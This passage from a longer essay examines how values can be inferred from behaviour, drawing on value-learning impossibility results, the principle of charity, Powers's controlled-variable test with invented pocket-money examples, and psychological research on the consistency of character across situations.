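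A commenter on that page asked why we shouldn't simply say that the agent has no values. A retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, and nobody thinks it wants anything. The commenter argued that one can model anything as if it had a utility function, just as one can put the earth at the centre of the solar system by adding enough epicycles. The author replied that odd influences sway many human values in much the same way, especially values people have never examined. Both points seem fair. The pen is a good comparison for the agent with the buttons but a weaker one for Ruth, who looked up an address and caught a second bus.

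### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Choosing the simplest pair that fits may not rule out silly pairs like the anti-rational Ruth, even though they seem needlessly complicated. To test this idea, Mindermann and Armstrong measured a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the silly pairs turned out to be surprisingly simple.

In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function reproduces everything Ruth does, so no such pair can be much shorter than a program for her behaviour alone. A pair whose planner ignores rewards is hardly longer than this minimum, because it consists of the program for her behaviour, an instruction to disregard the rewards, and a reward function full of zeros. A pair with a rational planner is about as short if its reward function gives 1 to whatever Ruth would do and 0 to everything else, which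 is nearly the same construction as the recipe for whole histories.

Adding two minus signs to the most sensible account of Ruth, one in front of the reward function and one inside the planner, gives the anti-rational Ruth. The signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones. A sensible account has to divide Ruth's acts into successes and mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't show which are which. It would also have to specify how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for something, and why the shift seems to be bigger for chocolate than for wine. People don't agree on which acts are mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their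 minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

One technical way around this is to change the programming language, since a program's length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth takes up a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as putting in the two minus signs, have short programs. This requirement is reasonable, because without it the choice of language could decide the answer in advance.

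The minus signs are the strongest objection because that part of the argument doesn't rely on the conjecture. A preference for short programs would at best give the Ruth who likes returning wallets an advantage of a few characters over the Ruth who hates it, which is too little to justify a judgement about what kind of person she is.

### Charity

In practice, Ruth's friends never consider that she might hate returning wallets and do it by mistake. They are applying what philosophers of language call the principle of *charity*. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that we can't interpret a person at all unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true and that her attitudes are mostly consistent. David Lewis's 1974 version also covers desires. He argued that we should represent someone as believing and wanting what she ought to, given the life she has had, and as acting in ways that make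 sense in light of those beliefs and desires.

This rules out the middle row of the table. To return the wallet, Ruth had to find the licence, read the address, choose the right bus and ring the bell. On the anti-rational account, she did all of this skilfully to bring about the outcome she least wanted. She also told a friend that she was glad the owner had his money back, and on this account we would have to reverse that remark too.

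Lewis requires an interpreter to be charitable and to make sense of the person's behaviour. These two requirements keep each other in check as long as the interpreter considers enough of that behaviour. Charity alone might make people seem nicer than they are. For example, a charitable interpreter would credit Colm with wanting not to hurt the neighbour who parks across his drive, because Colm ought to want that. But if Colm would hit his neighbour when no police were around, crediting him with that desire would make his behaviour hard to explain.

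The principle is less useful when two explanations both give a person a respectable motive. Ruth may have returned the wallet because she felt sorry for the owner, or because she likes to think of herself as honest. The principle also depends on the interpreter's idea of what people ought to want. An interpreter who sees no point in religious fasting may decide that a devout man who skips lunch is making a mistake.

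Mindermann and Armstrong would not object to charity as such. They observe that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often reach the same conclusions. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*.

The main disagreement is about what these assumptions are for. In the table, one row is supposed to be the truth about Ruth, and charity looks like a guess about which row that is. On Davidson's and Lewis's view, roughly, to want something is to be a creature whose best interpretation includes that want. There is then no hidden fact that Ruth detests returning wallets, beyond everything she does and tells people. This is persuasive for the wallet, because it is hard to see what such a fact would amount to. It is less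 persuasive for the man who fasts, since two interpreters with different ideas of a sensible life could each think their own interpretation was best.

### Patterns that compress

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that depends less on the interpreter's ideals. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full, even if the shorter description allows for some errors. Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires is justified because it lets us predict their actions from far less information than we would otherwise need.

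Suppose Ruth has been in 1,000 situations where she could have hurt somebody for her own convenience, and she avoided it in 990 of them. Recording every case separately takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, or 1,000 bits. Her friends could instead write "she avoids hurting people" and list the ten exceptions. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten cases out of 1,000, so specifying the exceptions takes about 78 bits, plus a short sentence for the rule. Her friends can also use the rule to guess what she will do in case 1,001, which they can't do from the full list alone.

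The recipe for whole histories fails this test. Its utility function contains a complete list of what Ruth would do, so it compresses nothing, and nobody could use it to predict an act that wasn't already on the list. The test also gives reason to distrust a function that fits only because somebody has added a separate taste for each awkward choice.

Compression does not rule out the minus signs. "She wants to hurt people and reliably does the opposite of what she wants" compresses the 1,000 cases just as well and makes the same predictions. Dennett could answer that two descriptions with the same predictions describe the same pattern, just as equivalent Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperature. He also thought that two interpreters could find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which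 of them was right.

### Deciding which acts are mistakes

Researchers who want a definite answer usually add an assumption about the planner. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If Ruth values returning a wallet 2 units more than keeping it, she returns it with probability *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or about 88% of the time. An observer who knows she returns it 88% of the time can work backwards to the difference of 2 units.

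The assumption rules out the anti-rational Ruth, since a noisily rational person can't choose the worse option most of the time. It fails for the same reason with people who keep making the same mistake, like the three-year-olds with the trays of treats. Mindermann and Armstrong note that human errors are often systematic in this way.

Another commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested assuming only that people learn. Suppose a very young child is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries, which alone doesn't prove what it prefers. By the fiftieth time, it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people increasingly choose what they prefer as they gain experience, we can treat the early choices of the cricket as mistakes. We also learn that crying and smiling are evidence of what the child prefers,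 and we can use that evidence elsewhere.

This assumption is attractive because it concerns a change over time and doesn't require the child to be good at choosing. But the unwilling addict also gets better at obtaining the drug with practice. An observer who relied on learning alone would conclude that the addict had discovered what he liked. To avoid that conclusion, the observer needs a further assumption, perhaps that the addict's disgust afterwards counts for more than his improvement at getting the drug.

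Each of these assumptions works in the cases that inspired it, and people notice where it fails because they already have an opinion about what the child or the addict wants. So we can test the assumptions, in a sense, against other human judgements. People largely agree about cupcakes and wallets. They agree less about Allais's gambles, and there it may be wiser to leave the question open than to choose an assumption that forces an answer.

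### States of mind or summaries of choice

The table describes either three possible truths about Ruth or one truth written in three ways, depending on what a preference is. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades. *Behaviourists* about preference hold that a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, while *mentalists* hold that it is a state of mind that helps to cause those choices.

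Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended mentalism in 2016 by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists infer electrons from the readings on their instruments, but they don't think an electron is a summary of those readings. Similarly, choices can be evidence for a preference without constituting it, and economists may use other evidence if they can get it. On this view, the three rows really are rivals. What Ruth tells people and the internal causes of her behaviour could both be evidence about which is true, although they need interpreting too.

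Critics of behaviourism often point out that choices reveal little without beliefs. Suppose a man at the bus stop falsely claims the wallet and Ruth hands it to him. In one sense she has chosen to give £60 to a thief. Johanna Thoma, who defended a behavioural view in 2021, accepts that we have to describe the options as Ruth understood them, and that this brings in some facts about her mind. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism about options, and argues that the preference between those options can still be a pattern in what Ruth chooses. The same concession would resolve the case of Sen's guest, provided we know she thinks of the last apple as the last one.

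Francesco Guala rejects both sides in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), arguing that preferences are dispositions that depend on the person's beliefs, and that quite different underlying causes can produce the same disposition. This would explain why economists can study preferences without deciding how the mind works. His view is also close to the invariant reading of a value claim. For him, Ruth's preference might be a disposition to return a wallet when she believes it belongs to somebody else, which she has on every row of the table. Her friends could establish that disposition without choosing between the rows, but the friend wondering whether to hide the driving licence would still need to know whether Ruth wants the money.

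## Finding what stays constant while behaviour varies

On Guala's view, Ruth's friends are looking for a disposition to return things that she believes belong to somebody else. She may never do this the same way twice. She took the wallet back by bus, another time she ran after a man who had left his umbrella in a café, and once she posted a set of keys to the address on the tag. These acts have little in common except that somebody got his property back. If she had made the same movements every time, her friends would suspect a habit or a tic.

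### Results and rules

The constant is often a result that a person reaches by different means. For example, a man usually walks his daughter to school, drives her if it is raining, and asks a neighbour to take her when the car won't start, but in each case she gets there by nine.

In other cases, the person follows a constant rule for choosing acts, and the results vary. An umpire at a village tennis club calls each ball in or out according to where he saw it land. His best friend loses a match because of one of his calls on a Saturday, and wins the cup because of another the next Saturday. An observer could not work out his rule from a list of winners and would have to compare his calls with the marks on the court.

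We could also accurately describe the umpire as producing a constant result, which is that his calls match the bounces. The choice of description makes no difference in ordinary matches, but it matters in unusual cases, such as one where a single wrong call by the umpire would prevent several by someone else.

### Goals as persistence under disturbance

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he looks for a way over it. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, while Romeo has a fixed goal and changes his path as often as he needs to.

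Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to describe purpose using only what an object does and what affects it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The three observed that when we decide to drink a glass of water, we select a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions.

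Rosenblueth and his co-authors explained how this could work through *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that steers towards its target works this way, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movements aren't heading for any final condition. Feedback can also go wrong. They described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water, until it spills. These patients still have the purpose but keep overshooting when they correct their movements.

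Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and conceded that this was vague. They also described the goal as a definite relation to another object or event. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat crouching at an empty mousehole has a goal, but there is no mouse for it to be related to.

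Later philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, gave more weight to what the animal would do if circumstances changed. Nagel looked for *plasticity*, the animal's ability to reach the same end by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistence*, its tendency to compensate when something pushes it off course. This helps with the cat, which would adjust its pounce to a mouse's movements if one appeared, even if none ever does.

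*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay mostly about artificial systems, illustrates a similar pair of ideas with a laboratory rat. The rat has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. Someone then puts the rat six steps away. If we expect it to walk all six steps and press the lever, rather than stop after three and paw the air, we are treating it as having a goal. In the essay's account, having a goal requires both a stable end and some skill at getting round obstacles. A cactus has a stable end, survival, but lacks the skill. Its spines help it survive by keeping animals off, but it goes on growing them in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it.

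### Powers's test

These definitions help only if an observer can tell which goal a person is pursuing. The control theorist William Powers developed a test for this, and the psychologist Philip Runkel, in *Do it yourself*, describes a version that two friends can play with two rubber bands knotted together. Each friend hooks a finger through one end. One decides to keep the knot over a mark on the table, and the other moves her end and tries to guess what he is doing. His finger moves a lot, always opposite to hers, while the knot stays almost still.

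Powers called the thing that someone keeps steady in this way a *controlled variable*. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, put the idea behind it concisely: an organism's behaviour is some consequence of its output, and not the output itself. Looking for a controlled variable takes four steps:

1. Guess which variable the person is keeping steady.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if nobody resisted.
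3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual change with the predicted one. If the actual change is much smaller, and the person's actions account for the difference, the guess has passed so far.
4. Block the means that the person has been using, and see whether she finds a substitute.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed in experiments how well the comparison can work. A person held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a slowly changing random number to the bar's position. The task was to keep the bar level with a row of dots, and practised subjects kept it within about 2% of the screen's range. They could see the random number only through its effect on the bar, yet their hand movements were almost a mirror image of it, with a correlation normally above 0.99.

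The correlation between the bar's position and the hand movements was usually below 0.1, since the bar barely moved. A psychologist looking for the best correlate of the person's movements would therefore discard the bar's position, even though the bar was the one thing the person was watching. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, lists this lack of correlation among the key predictions of Powers's theory.

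In another experiment, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and the stick moved all of them at once. Each person secretly chose one to hold steady. To identify it, Powers calculated how much each bar's position would vary if the person's movements were unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how much it did vary:

*S* = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

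An *S* of 0 means the person is doing nothing to steady the bar. For the chosen bar, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, so its position varied 25 to 100 times less than expected. For the other bars, *S* came close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

Powers then covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, and the person lost control of it, whereas covering the other bars made no difference. This checks that the person can perceive what she is supposed to be controlling. It differs from the fourth step above, which resembles the wall in James's example. Powers's subjects had only one stick, so they could not have found a substitute for it.

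He also asked people to hold some other feature of the display steady, without telling them which. Many were baffled at first, but eventually they found they could, for instance, keep two bars level with each other. Both bars moved up and down, so neither would have passed the test alone, but the gap between them stayed the same.

### Two children and ten pounds

In another invented example, Marta divides £10 between her children, Leo and Ines, every Saturday. Their grandmother sometimes gives one of them extra. We guess that Marta keeps the children's totals equal, so we track the difference between those totals.

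| Week | Grandmother gives | Gap if Marta gives £5 each | Marta gives Leo | Marta gives Ines | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4 to Leo | £4 | £3 | £7 | £0 |
| 2 | Nothing | £0 | £5 | £5 | £0 |
| 3 | £6 to Ines | £6 | £8 | £2 | £0 |
| 4 | £8 to Leo | £8 | £1.50 | £8.50 | £1 |

If Marta had not responded to the gifts, the average gap would have been £4.50. It was 25p, so she removed about 94% of it. The totals varied much more. Leo finished with anything from £5 to £9.50, which counts against the idea that she was trying to give him a particular amount.

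Nobody disturbed her spending, so its steadiness shows very little, even though at exactly £10 every week it looks even steadier than the gap. To find out whether she cares about spending £10, someone would have to give her an extra £20 and see what she did with it.

In week 5, the grandmother gives Leo £4 and Marta has left her purse at work. Marta might ask the grandmother to give Ines £4 as well, or take Ines swimming later and pay by card. Either substitute would suggest that she cares about equal shares, and not just about dividing banknotes neatly. If she does nothing, that is some evidence against the guess, although she may think that one week doesn't matter. It is stronger evidence if she knew of an easy substitute.

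The grandmother could run the equivalent of Powers's cardboard strip test by giving Leo £10 without Marta knowing. If Marta has been closing the gap, it should now stay open. If it closes anyway, somebody else is responsible, and Leo may have been sharing with his sister all along.

Someone who studied only what Marta hands out could mistake an effect of her fixed budget for a law of her behaviour. For every £1 that Leo receives from his grandmother, she moves about 50p of his pocket money to Ines, because moving 50p within a fixed £10 changes the gap by £1. If she could add to the £10, she might give Ines an extra £1 and leave Leo's money alone. Powers found the same thing when he altered how strongly the stick moved the bar at different points. People's hand movements changed to compensate, and most of them noticed nothing different about the task.

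### Interventions and their range

Marta's gap was small in all four weeks, but that is only a behavioural regularity. To say it would stay small in other weeks, her friends need some idea of what it takes for a pattern to hold when somebody changes the circumstances. The philosopher James Woodward gave an influential account of this in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

For Woodward, an *intervention* is a change that somebody makes to one thing from outside, where the change can affect a second thing only through the first. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one, so the link between the reading and the weather does not hold under that intervention. A generalisation is *invariant* if it would still hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates.

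If the grandmother gives Leo money because he has been ill, his illness may also affect how Marta treats Ines, and the effects of the illness and the money will be hard to separate. Tossing a coin to decide which child gets the money avoids this problem.

Invariance also comes in degrees. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is great enough to bend it out of shape. A stronger spring stretches proportionally over a wider range of weights. Similarly, Marta's shares might stay equal after gifts of £8 but not after the grandmother decides to pay for Leo's university education, and the claim about her would still be true of pocket money. Woodward's account doesn't establish whether an invariant pattern is a value, because it also applies to springs, which have no values.

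In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint offered a definition that comes closer to purpose. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, its *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. This definition naturally raises the question of how far someone can push the system from the target before it stops coming back.

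Marta's pocket money can close a gap of up to £10. If Leo receives £14 from his grandmother, a gap of at least £4 will remain even if Marta gives Ines everything she has. This would show that she lacked the money to close it, not that she had stopped caring about equal shares. Anyone who tests a value claim with an extreme case has to check whether the person could have done any better.

Flint's definition doesn't require separating the agent from her surroundings. The whole household could be the optimising system, and then it makes no difference whether Marta or Leo closes the gap. That would be useful for a claim about a family or a village, but less so for one about Marta. The definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. James's wall distinguishes Marta from the ball fairly well, since the ball will stop behind any ledge high enough to hold it, whereas she would try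 something else.

The test for a controlled variable does not distinguish what a person values from what her body regulates. Her body keeps its temperature near 37°C by sweating, shivering and changing the blood flow to her skin. Her temperature passes the test because it stays constant while the means of controlling it vary, but nobody would call it one of her values. The test is therefore better at finding what a person might value than at showing that she values it.

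### Where the test misleads

Two variables can move together until someone finds a disturbance that separates them. Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a person seems to be controlling the size of one disk among several, as long as the other disks stay the same. When the others change, it becomes clear that she has been controlling its size relative to theirs. The instructions she was given don't establish which variable she is controlling, because people may not be controlling what they were asked to control.

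Marta's equal shares may likewise coincide with something else, such as quiet. Suppose Ines screams whenever Leo gets more than she does. Marta could then be equalising the money only for a peaceful Saturday, and she would still pass every step of the test by resisting the grandmother's gifts and finding a substitute when she had no cash. To separate the two, the grandmother could give Leo money while Ines is away at camp and will never hear of it. If Marta no longer tries to even out the shares, she probably wanted the quiet.

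If she continues, equal shares might still be a means to some further end, such as her mother's good opinion. Each new test can rule out a particular end, but not every end someone could think of. Her friends can reasonably stop testing when the remaining explanations are far-fetched, though they may disagree about when that is.

The fourth step can also make a real goal look absent. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* mentions a sprinter who wants to win a gold medal but wouldn't poison the other runners, even if he could get away with it. If an injury interrupted his training, he would look for other ways to get fit. If poison were the only means left, he would rather lose than use it. An observer who saw only his refusal to use poison might conclude that he didn't care about winning, but he wants to win by running faster than everyone else. Failing to switch to another means is therefore evidence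 against a goal only if the person considers that means acceptable.

Some values have no target level for the person to defend, but the test was designed for things that do, like hunger, where an animal wants a certain amount of food. Powers considered an animal that gets one pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. If it is keeping its food supply at a rate *r*, and the experimenter adds free pellets at a rate *d*, it should press at a rate of *n* × (*r* − *d*). For example, using invented numbers, an animal that wants 10 pellets an hour and must press 20 times for each should press 200 times an hour. It should press only 120 times an hour when the experimenter adds 4 free pellets an hour, and stop when she adds 10. Powers cited animal experiments that fit this prediction.

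A person who loves music may not behave like this. If a friend gives her tickets to ten concerts, she may go to all ten and buy a ticket to an eleventh. She resists a shortage of music but not a surplus, so a test that requires resistance in both directions will miss what she values. Curiosity may be similar, since an answer often leads to another question. A defender of Powers could suggest that the music lover is controlling something subtler, such as how often she hears music that is new to her. That would be worth testing, but if the defender invents a subtler variable after each failure, the theory will fit anyone's behaviour.

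### Rules without a ranking of outcomes

A person can follow a constant rule without ranking outcomes in any constant way. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes the claim that an agent pursues some outcome on every occasion from the claim that there is a single outcome it pursues on every occasion. The essay uses this distinction to argue about AI, but it also applies to a plumber who does whatever his customers ask, provided that it's safe. In one house he is trying to produce a hot bath, and in the next a dry ceiling. He plans for results and follows the same rule in both, yet he need not be working towards any overall state of the town's plumbing.

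His rule might not come from a ranking in which safe outcomes are better than unsafe ones, as the umpire's case shows. Just before a close match, the organiser tells the umpire to make one wrong call in favour of the organiser's son. The umpire believes that if he refuses, the organiser's brother will umpire the remaining five matches and cheat in all of them. If he ranks tournaments by how few wrong calls they contain, he should make the wrong call, because one is fewer than five, but if his rule is to call each ball as he sees it, he should refuse.

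Until that conversation, the two umpires would have behaved identically. We can still represent the refusal as maximising utility by assigning an enormous negative utility to *this umpire making a wrong call now*, but that only restates his rule in numbers, like the recipe for whole histories. Not wanting to hurt people may sometimes be a similar rule, about one's own acts rather than the total amount of harm.

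Marta has a rule that conflicts with expected utility more directly. She has one circus ticket and doesn't mind which child goes, but she would much rather toss a coin than hand the ticket to either of them. The economist Mark Machina described a mother like this in 1989. If Leo going and Ines going both have utility *u*, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5*u* + 0.5*u*, which is also *u*. No assignment of utilities to these two outcomes can make the toss better than both of them.

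Leo wins the toss. Ines points out that her mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Leo the ticket, and asks her to toss again. Marta refuses, because Ines has had her fair chance. An observer can restore a consistent ranking, as with Sen's last apple, by treating a ticket won in a fair toss and a ticket handed over by Marta as different outcomes, but the observer has to understand her rule first.

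## Measuring consistency across ordinary situations

Calling someone honest or kind is a claim about how they behave across many situations, and a girl who never copies in class might still cheat at cards. Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether people who behave well in one everyday situation also behave well in others. They have found that a single act predicts another poorly, but the average of many acts predicts the average of many others very well.

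### One act as a guide to another

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a study of honesty, altruism and self-control in children. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, puts the sample at 10,865 children aged 8 to 16, from 23 communities across the United States. Hartshorne and May used 33 tests in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletics. In some of the honesty tests, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers.

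The average correlation between any two tests was only about 0.20, where 0 would mean that a child's score on one test was no guide to her score on the other and 1 would mean that it was a perfect guide. Suppose half the children cheat on each of two tests. With a correlation of 0.20, 60% of those who cheated on the first test would cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who had been honest. A teacher who used the first test to predict who would cheat on the second would be wrong about 40% of the children, compared with 50% if she guessed.

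The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this study and several others in 1968. According to Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 between people's behaviour in one situation and in another. The most talkative person at a party, for instance, is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many readers thought Mischel was denying that people have any consistent personality, and he complained in 1973 that they had misunderstood him.

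A correlation between two situations measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it can be low even when nearly everyone behaves consistently. For example, 100 guests might walk past an unattended coat on two evenings. If 98 leave it alone both times, one steals it only on the first evening and another steals it only on the second, the correlation between the evenings is about −0.01, although nearly everyone behaved the same way twice. These studies therefore help show whether one person is reliably more honest than another. They are much less help in testing the claim that people in general value honesty, which could be true even if nobody was reliably more honest than anybody else.

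### Averaging many acts

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein proposed that people differ in the central point around which their behaviour varies. One act is a bad measure of that point, but an average of many acts, which psychologists call an *aggregate*, is a better one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the improvement. If single acts correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* acts is

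*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average of *k* acts and the average of another *k* acts by the same people. For 25 acts, where any two correlate at 0.2, it is 5 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.86.

To see why, suppose that each act's score is the sum of a steady part, which differs from person to person, and a part that depends on the occasion. A correlation of 0.2 means that the steady part accounts for 20% of the variance and the occasion for 80%. Averaging 25 acts leaves the variance due to the steady part unchanged but divides the variance due to occasions by 25, from 80 to 3.2. The steady part then accounts for 20 out of 23.2, or 86%, of the variance in the averages. This assumes that the effects of different occasions are unrelated and that every act measures the steady part equally well.

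| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column matters when Ruth's friends want to know what she will do next. However long they watch her, the correlation between her past behaviour and a single further act can't exceed 0.45, the square root of 0.2, because the next act still depends mostly on the occasion. Her friends could predict fairly confidently that she will be kinder than Colm over the coming year, but they should be much less confident about which of the two will be kinder tomorrow morning.

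Fleeson found both halves of this pattern in people's daily lives. For a few weeks, his participants carried small electronic organisers and rated several times a day, from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour was. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the person's emotions did. Yet people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another.

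Later studies have found similar patterns, with somewhat different estimates of how much people vary. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in momentary ratings on these five traits, so roughly half was variation within the same person. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021), differences between people accounted for 31% to 55% of the variance in behaviour.

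Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested whether people's weekly averages are steady only because their weeks are alike. A librarian, for example, might be quiet on average because libraries are quiet. The researchers brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each, controlled the situations and had observers rate the behaviour. The averages were still highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80, so the participants' ordinary routines couldn't explain the consistency. Most of the variation was still within each person, and because observers made the ratings, that variation isn't just an artefact of how people rate themselves.

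People's general descriptions of themselves are weaker evidence than a long record of their behaviour. In 2009, Fleeson and Gallagher pooled 15 studies of daily life and found that personality questionnaire scores correlated between 0.42 and 0.56 with people's average behaviour. For extraversion, the correlation with behaviour at a single moment was about 0.18. *Personality Reported* argues that people answering a trait questionnaire attribute characteristics to themselves or others, so the scores can be useful without directly revealing regularities in behaviour.

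Averages therefore support a claim about what Ruth tends to do, but they don't by themselves show that she will very probably avoid hurting a stranger on each occasion within some range. To support the stronger claim, her friends need to know how often she fails and which occasions make her fail.

### If–then profiles

Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda thought psychologists were wrong to treat all the variation between occasions as noise. With other colleagues they recorded children's behaviour at a summer treatment camp, noting what had just happened to each child. Some children became verbally aggressive when another child teased them, while others did not. The invented children below have the same average:

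| Angry outbursts per 10 occasions | Teased by a child | Approached by a child | Warned by an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Oskar | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Nadia and Oskar behave alike on average, but anyone supervising them would quickly notice that they react differently to particular situations. If the same differences appear again next month, each child has a stable *if–then profile*, a pattern in how behaviour changes with the situation. Nadia's outbursts are then quite predictable, even though she is calm in one situation and furious in another.

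Which situations count as the same depends on the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of a man who becomes defensive both at the bowling alley and at the office, because he feels criticised in both. An observer who classified situations by location would miss this consistency. Observers have to group the situations before seeing how the man behaves, because if they group them afterwards, a profile, like a utility function, can fit any behaviour.

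The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that Mischel and Shoda's theory mostly relabelled common-sense ideas about beliefs and desires. This is a reasonable complaint about a scientific theory, but it is less damaging here because common-sense claims about people are what need testing. Ruth's friends could state her profile without jargon by saying that she slows down when she thinks somebody might get hurt and rushes when only her own lunch is at stake. A pattern like this can be a behavioural invariant, in the sense taken from Woodward, if it holds when somebody deliberately changes the situation.

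### The case against broad traits

*Situationism* is the view that situations explain behaviour better than broad character traits do. Around the turn of the century, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used it to attack theories of ethics that descend from Aristotle. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) held that a person who has a virtue will show the matching behaviour in any situation that calls for it, with a probability well above chance. He argued that most people do not meet this standard, because they may behave reliably in one narrow kind of situation, but slight changes can disrupt the pattern.

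His opening example was an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of some public telephones in shopping malls and left other slots empty. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson reported an experiment on students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way they passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. The experimenters had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they were already late. Croom reports that 63% of the students with time to spare offered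 help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those told they were late.

Harman and Doris also relied on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants obeyed orders to give a stranger seemingly dangerous electric shocks. They were struck by how small the influences on people's behaviour were. A compassionate person ought to be sensitive to another person's distress, and finding a ten-cent coin has no bearing on that distress. Harman concluded that there might be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense.

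The evidence from these two helping experiments is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Blevins and Murphy repeated the telephone experiment in 1974 and found that the dime had no effect. Weyant and Clark also found no effect in 1977, when they left a stamped letter for callers to post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges these replication problems but notes that many other studies have linked good moods to helping. Mood therefore seems likely to have some effect, but finding a dime seems unlikely to raise the share of people who help from 4% to 88%.

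Darley and Batson analysed data from only 40 students, of whom 16 helped. The only group sizes that fit the reported percentages are 8, 22 and 10, so the famous 10% figure represents one student. In 1978 Batson and other colleagues ran a related experiment with undergraduates. Being in a hurry reduced helping mainly among those who believed the experimenter badly needed them to arrive.

Even perfect replications would not show that individuals are inconsistent, because the researchers saw each person only once. Suppose each seminarian had a limit on how late he could be and still stop for the man. The most compassionate would stop even when very late, and the least compassionate only when early. Hurry would then greatly affect how many people helped, even though the students' order from most to least helpful never changed. Showing inconsistency requires observing the same people repeatedly,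 as Hartshorne and May did.

### What the critics say about character

Doris accepts that people have *local traits*, reliable tendencies in narrow kinds of situation. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, illustrates Doris's view with labels like "ambling-along-compassionate". Knowing about such traits is useful. In an example Upton takes from Doris, a woman who knows she is loyal to her husband only when sober can turn down dinner and drinks with a colleague who is attracted to her.

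Replacing a broad trait with a local one narrows the range of situations that a value claim covers. If the range is too narrow, the claim only restates what somebody has already done. For "helpful after finding a dime in a mall" to count as even a local trait, the person has to be helpful again when the same conditions return.

Many philosophers reply that the experimenters misjudged how the participants saw their situation. A student who hurried past the man in the alley may have been trying not to let down the people waiting for him, and Batson's later experiment fits this explanation. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored the noise. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005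 that people in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and don't realise how powerful that fear is.

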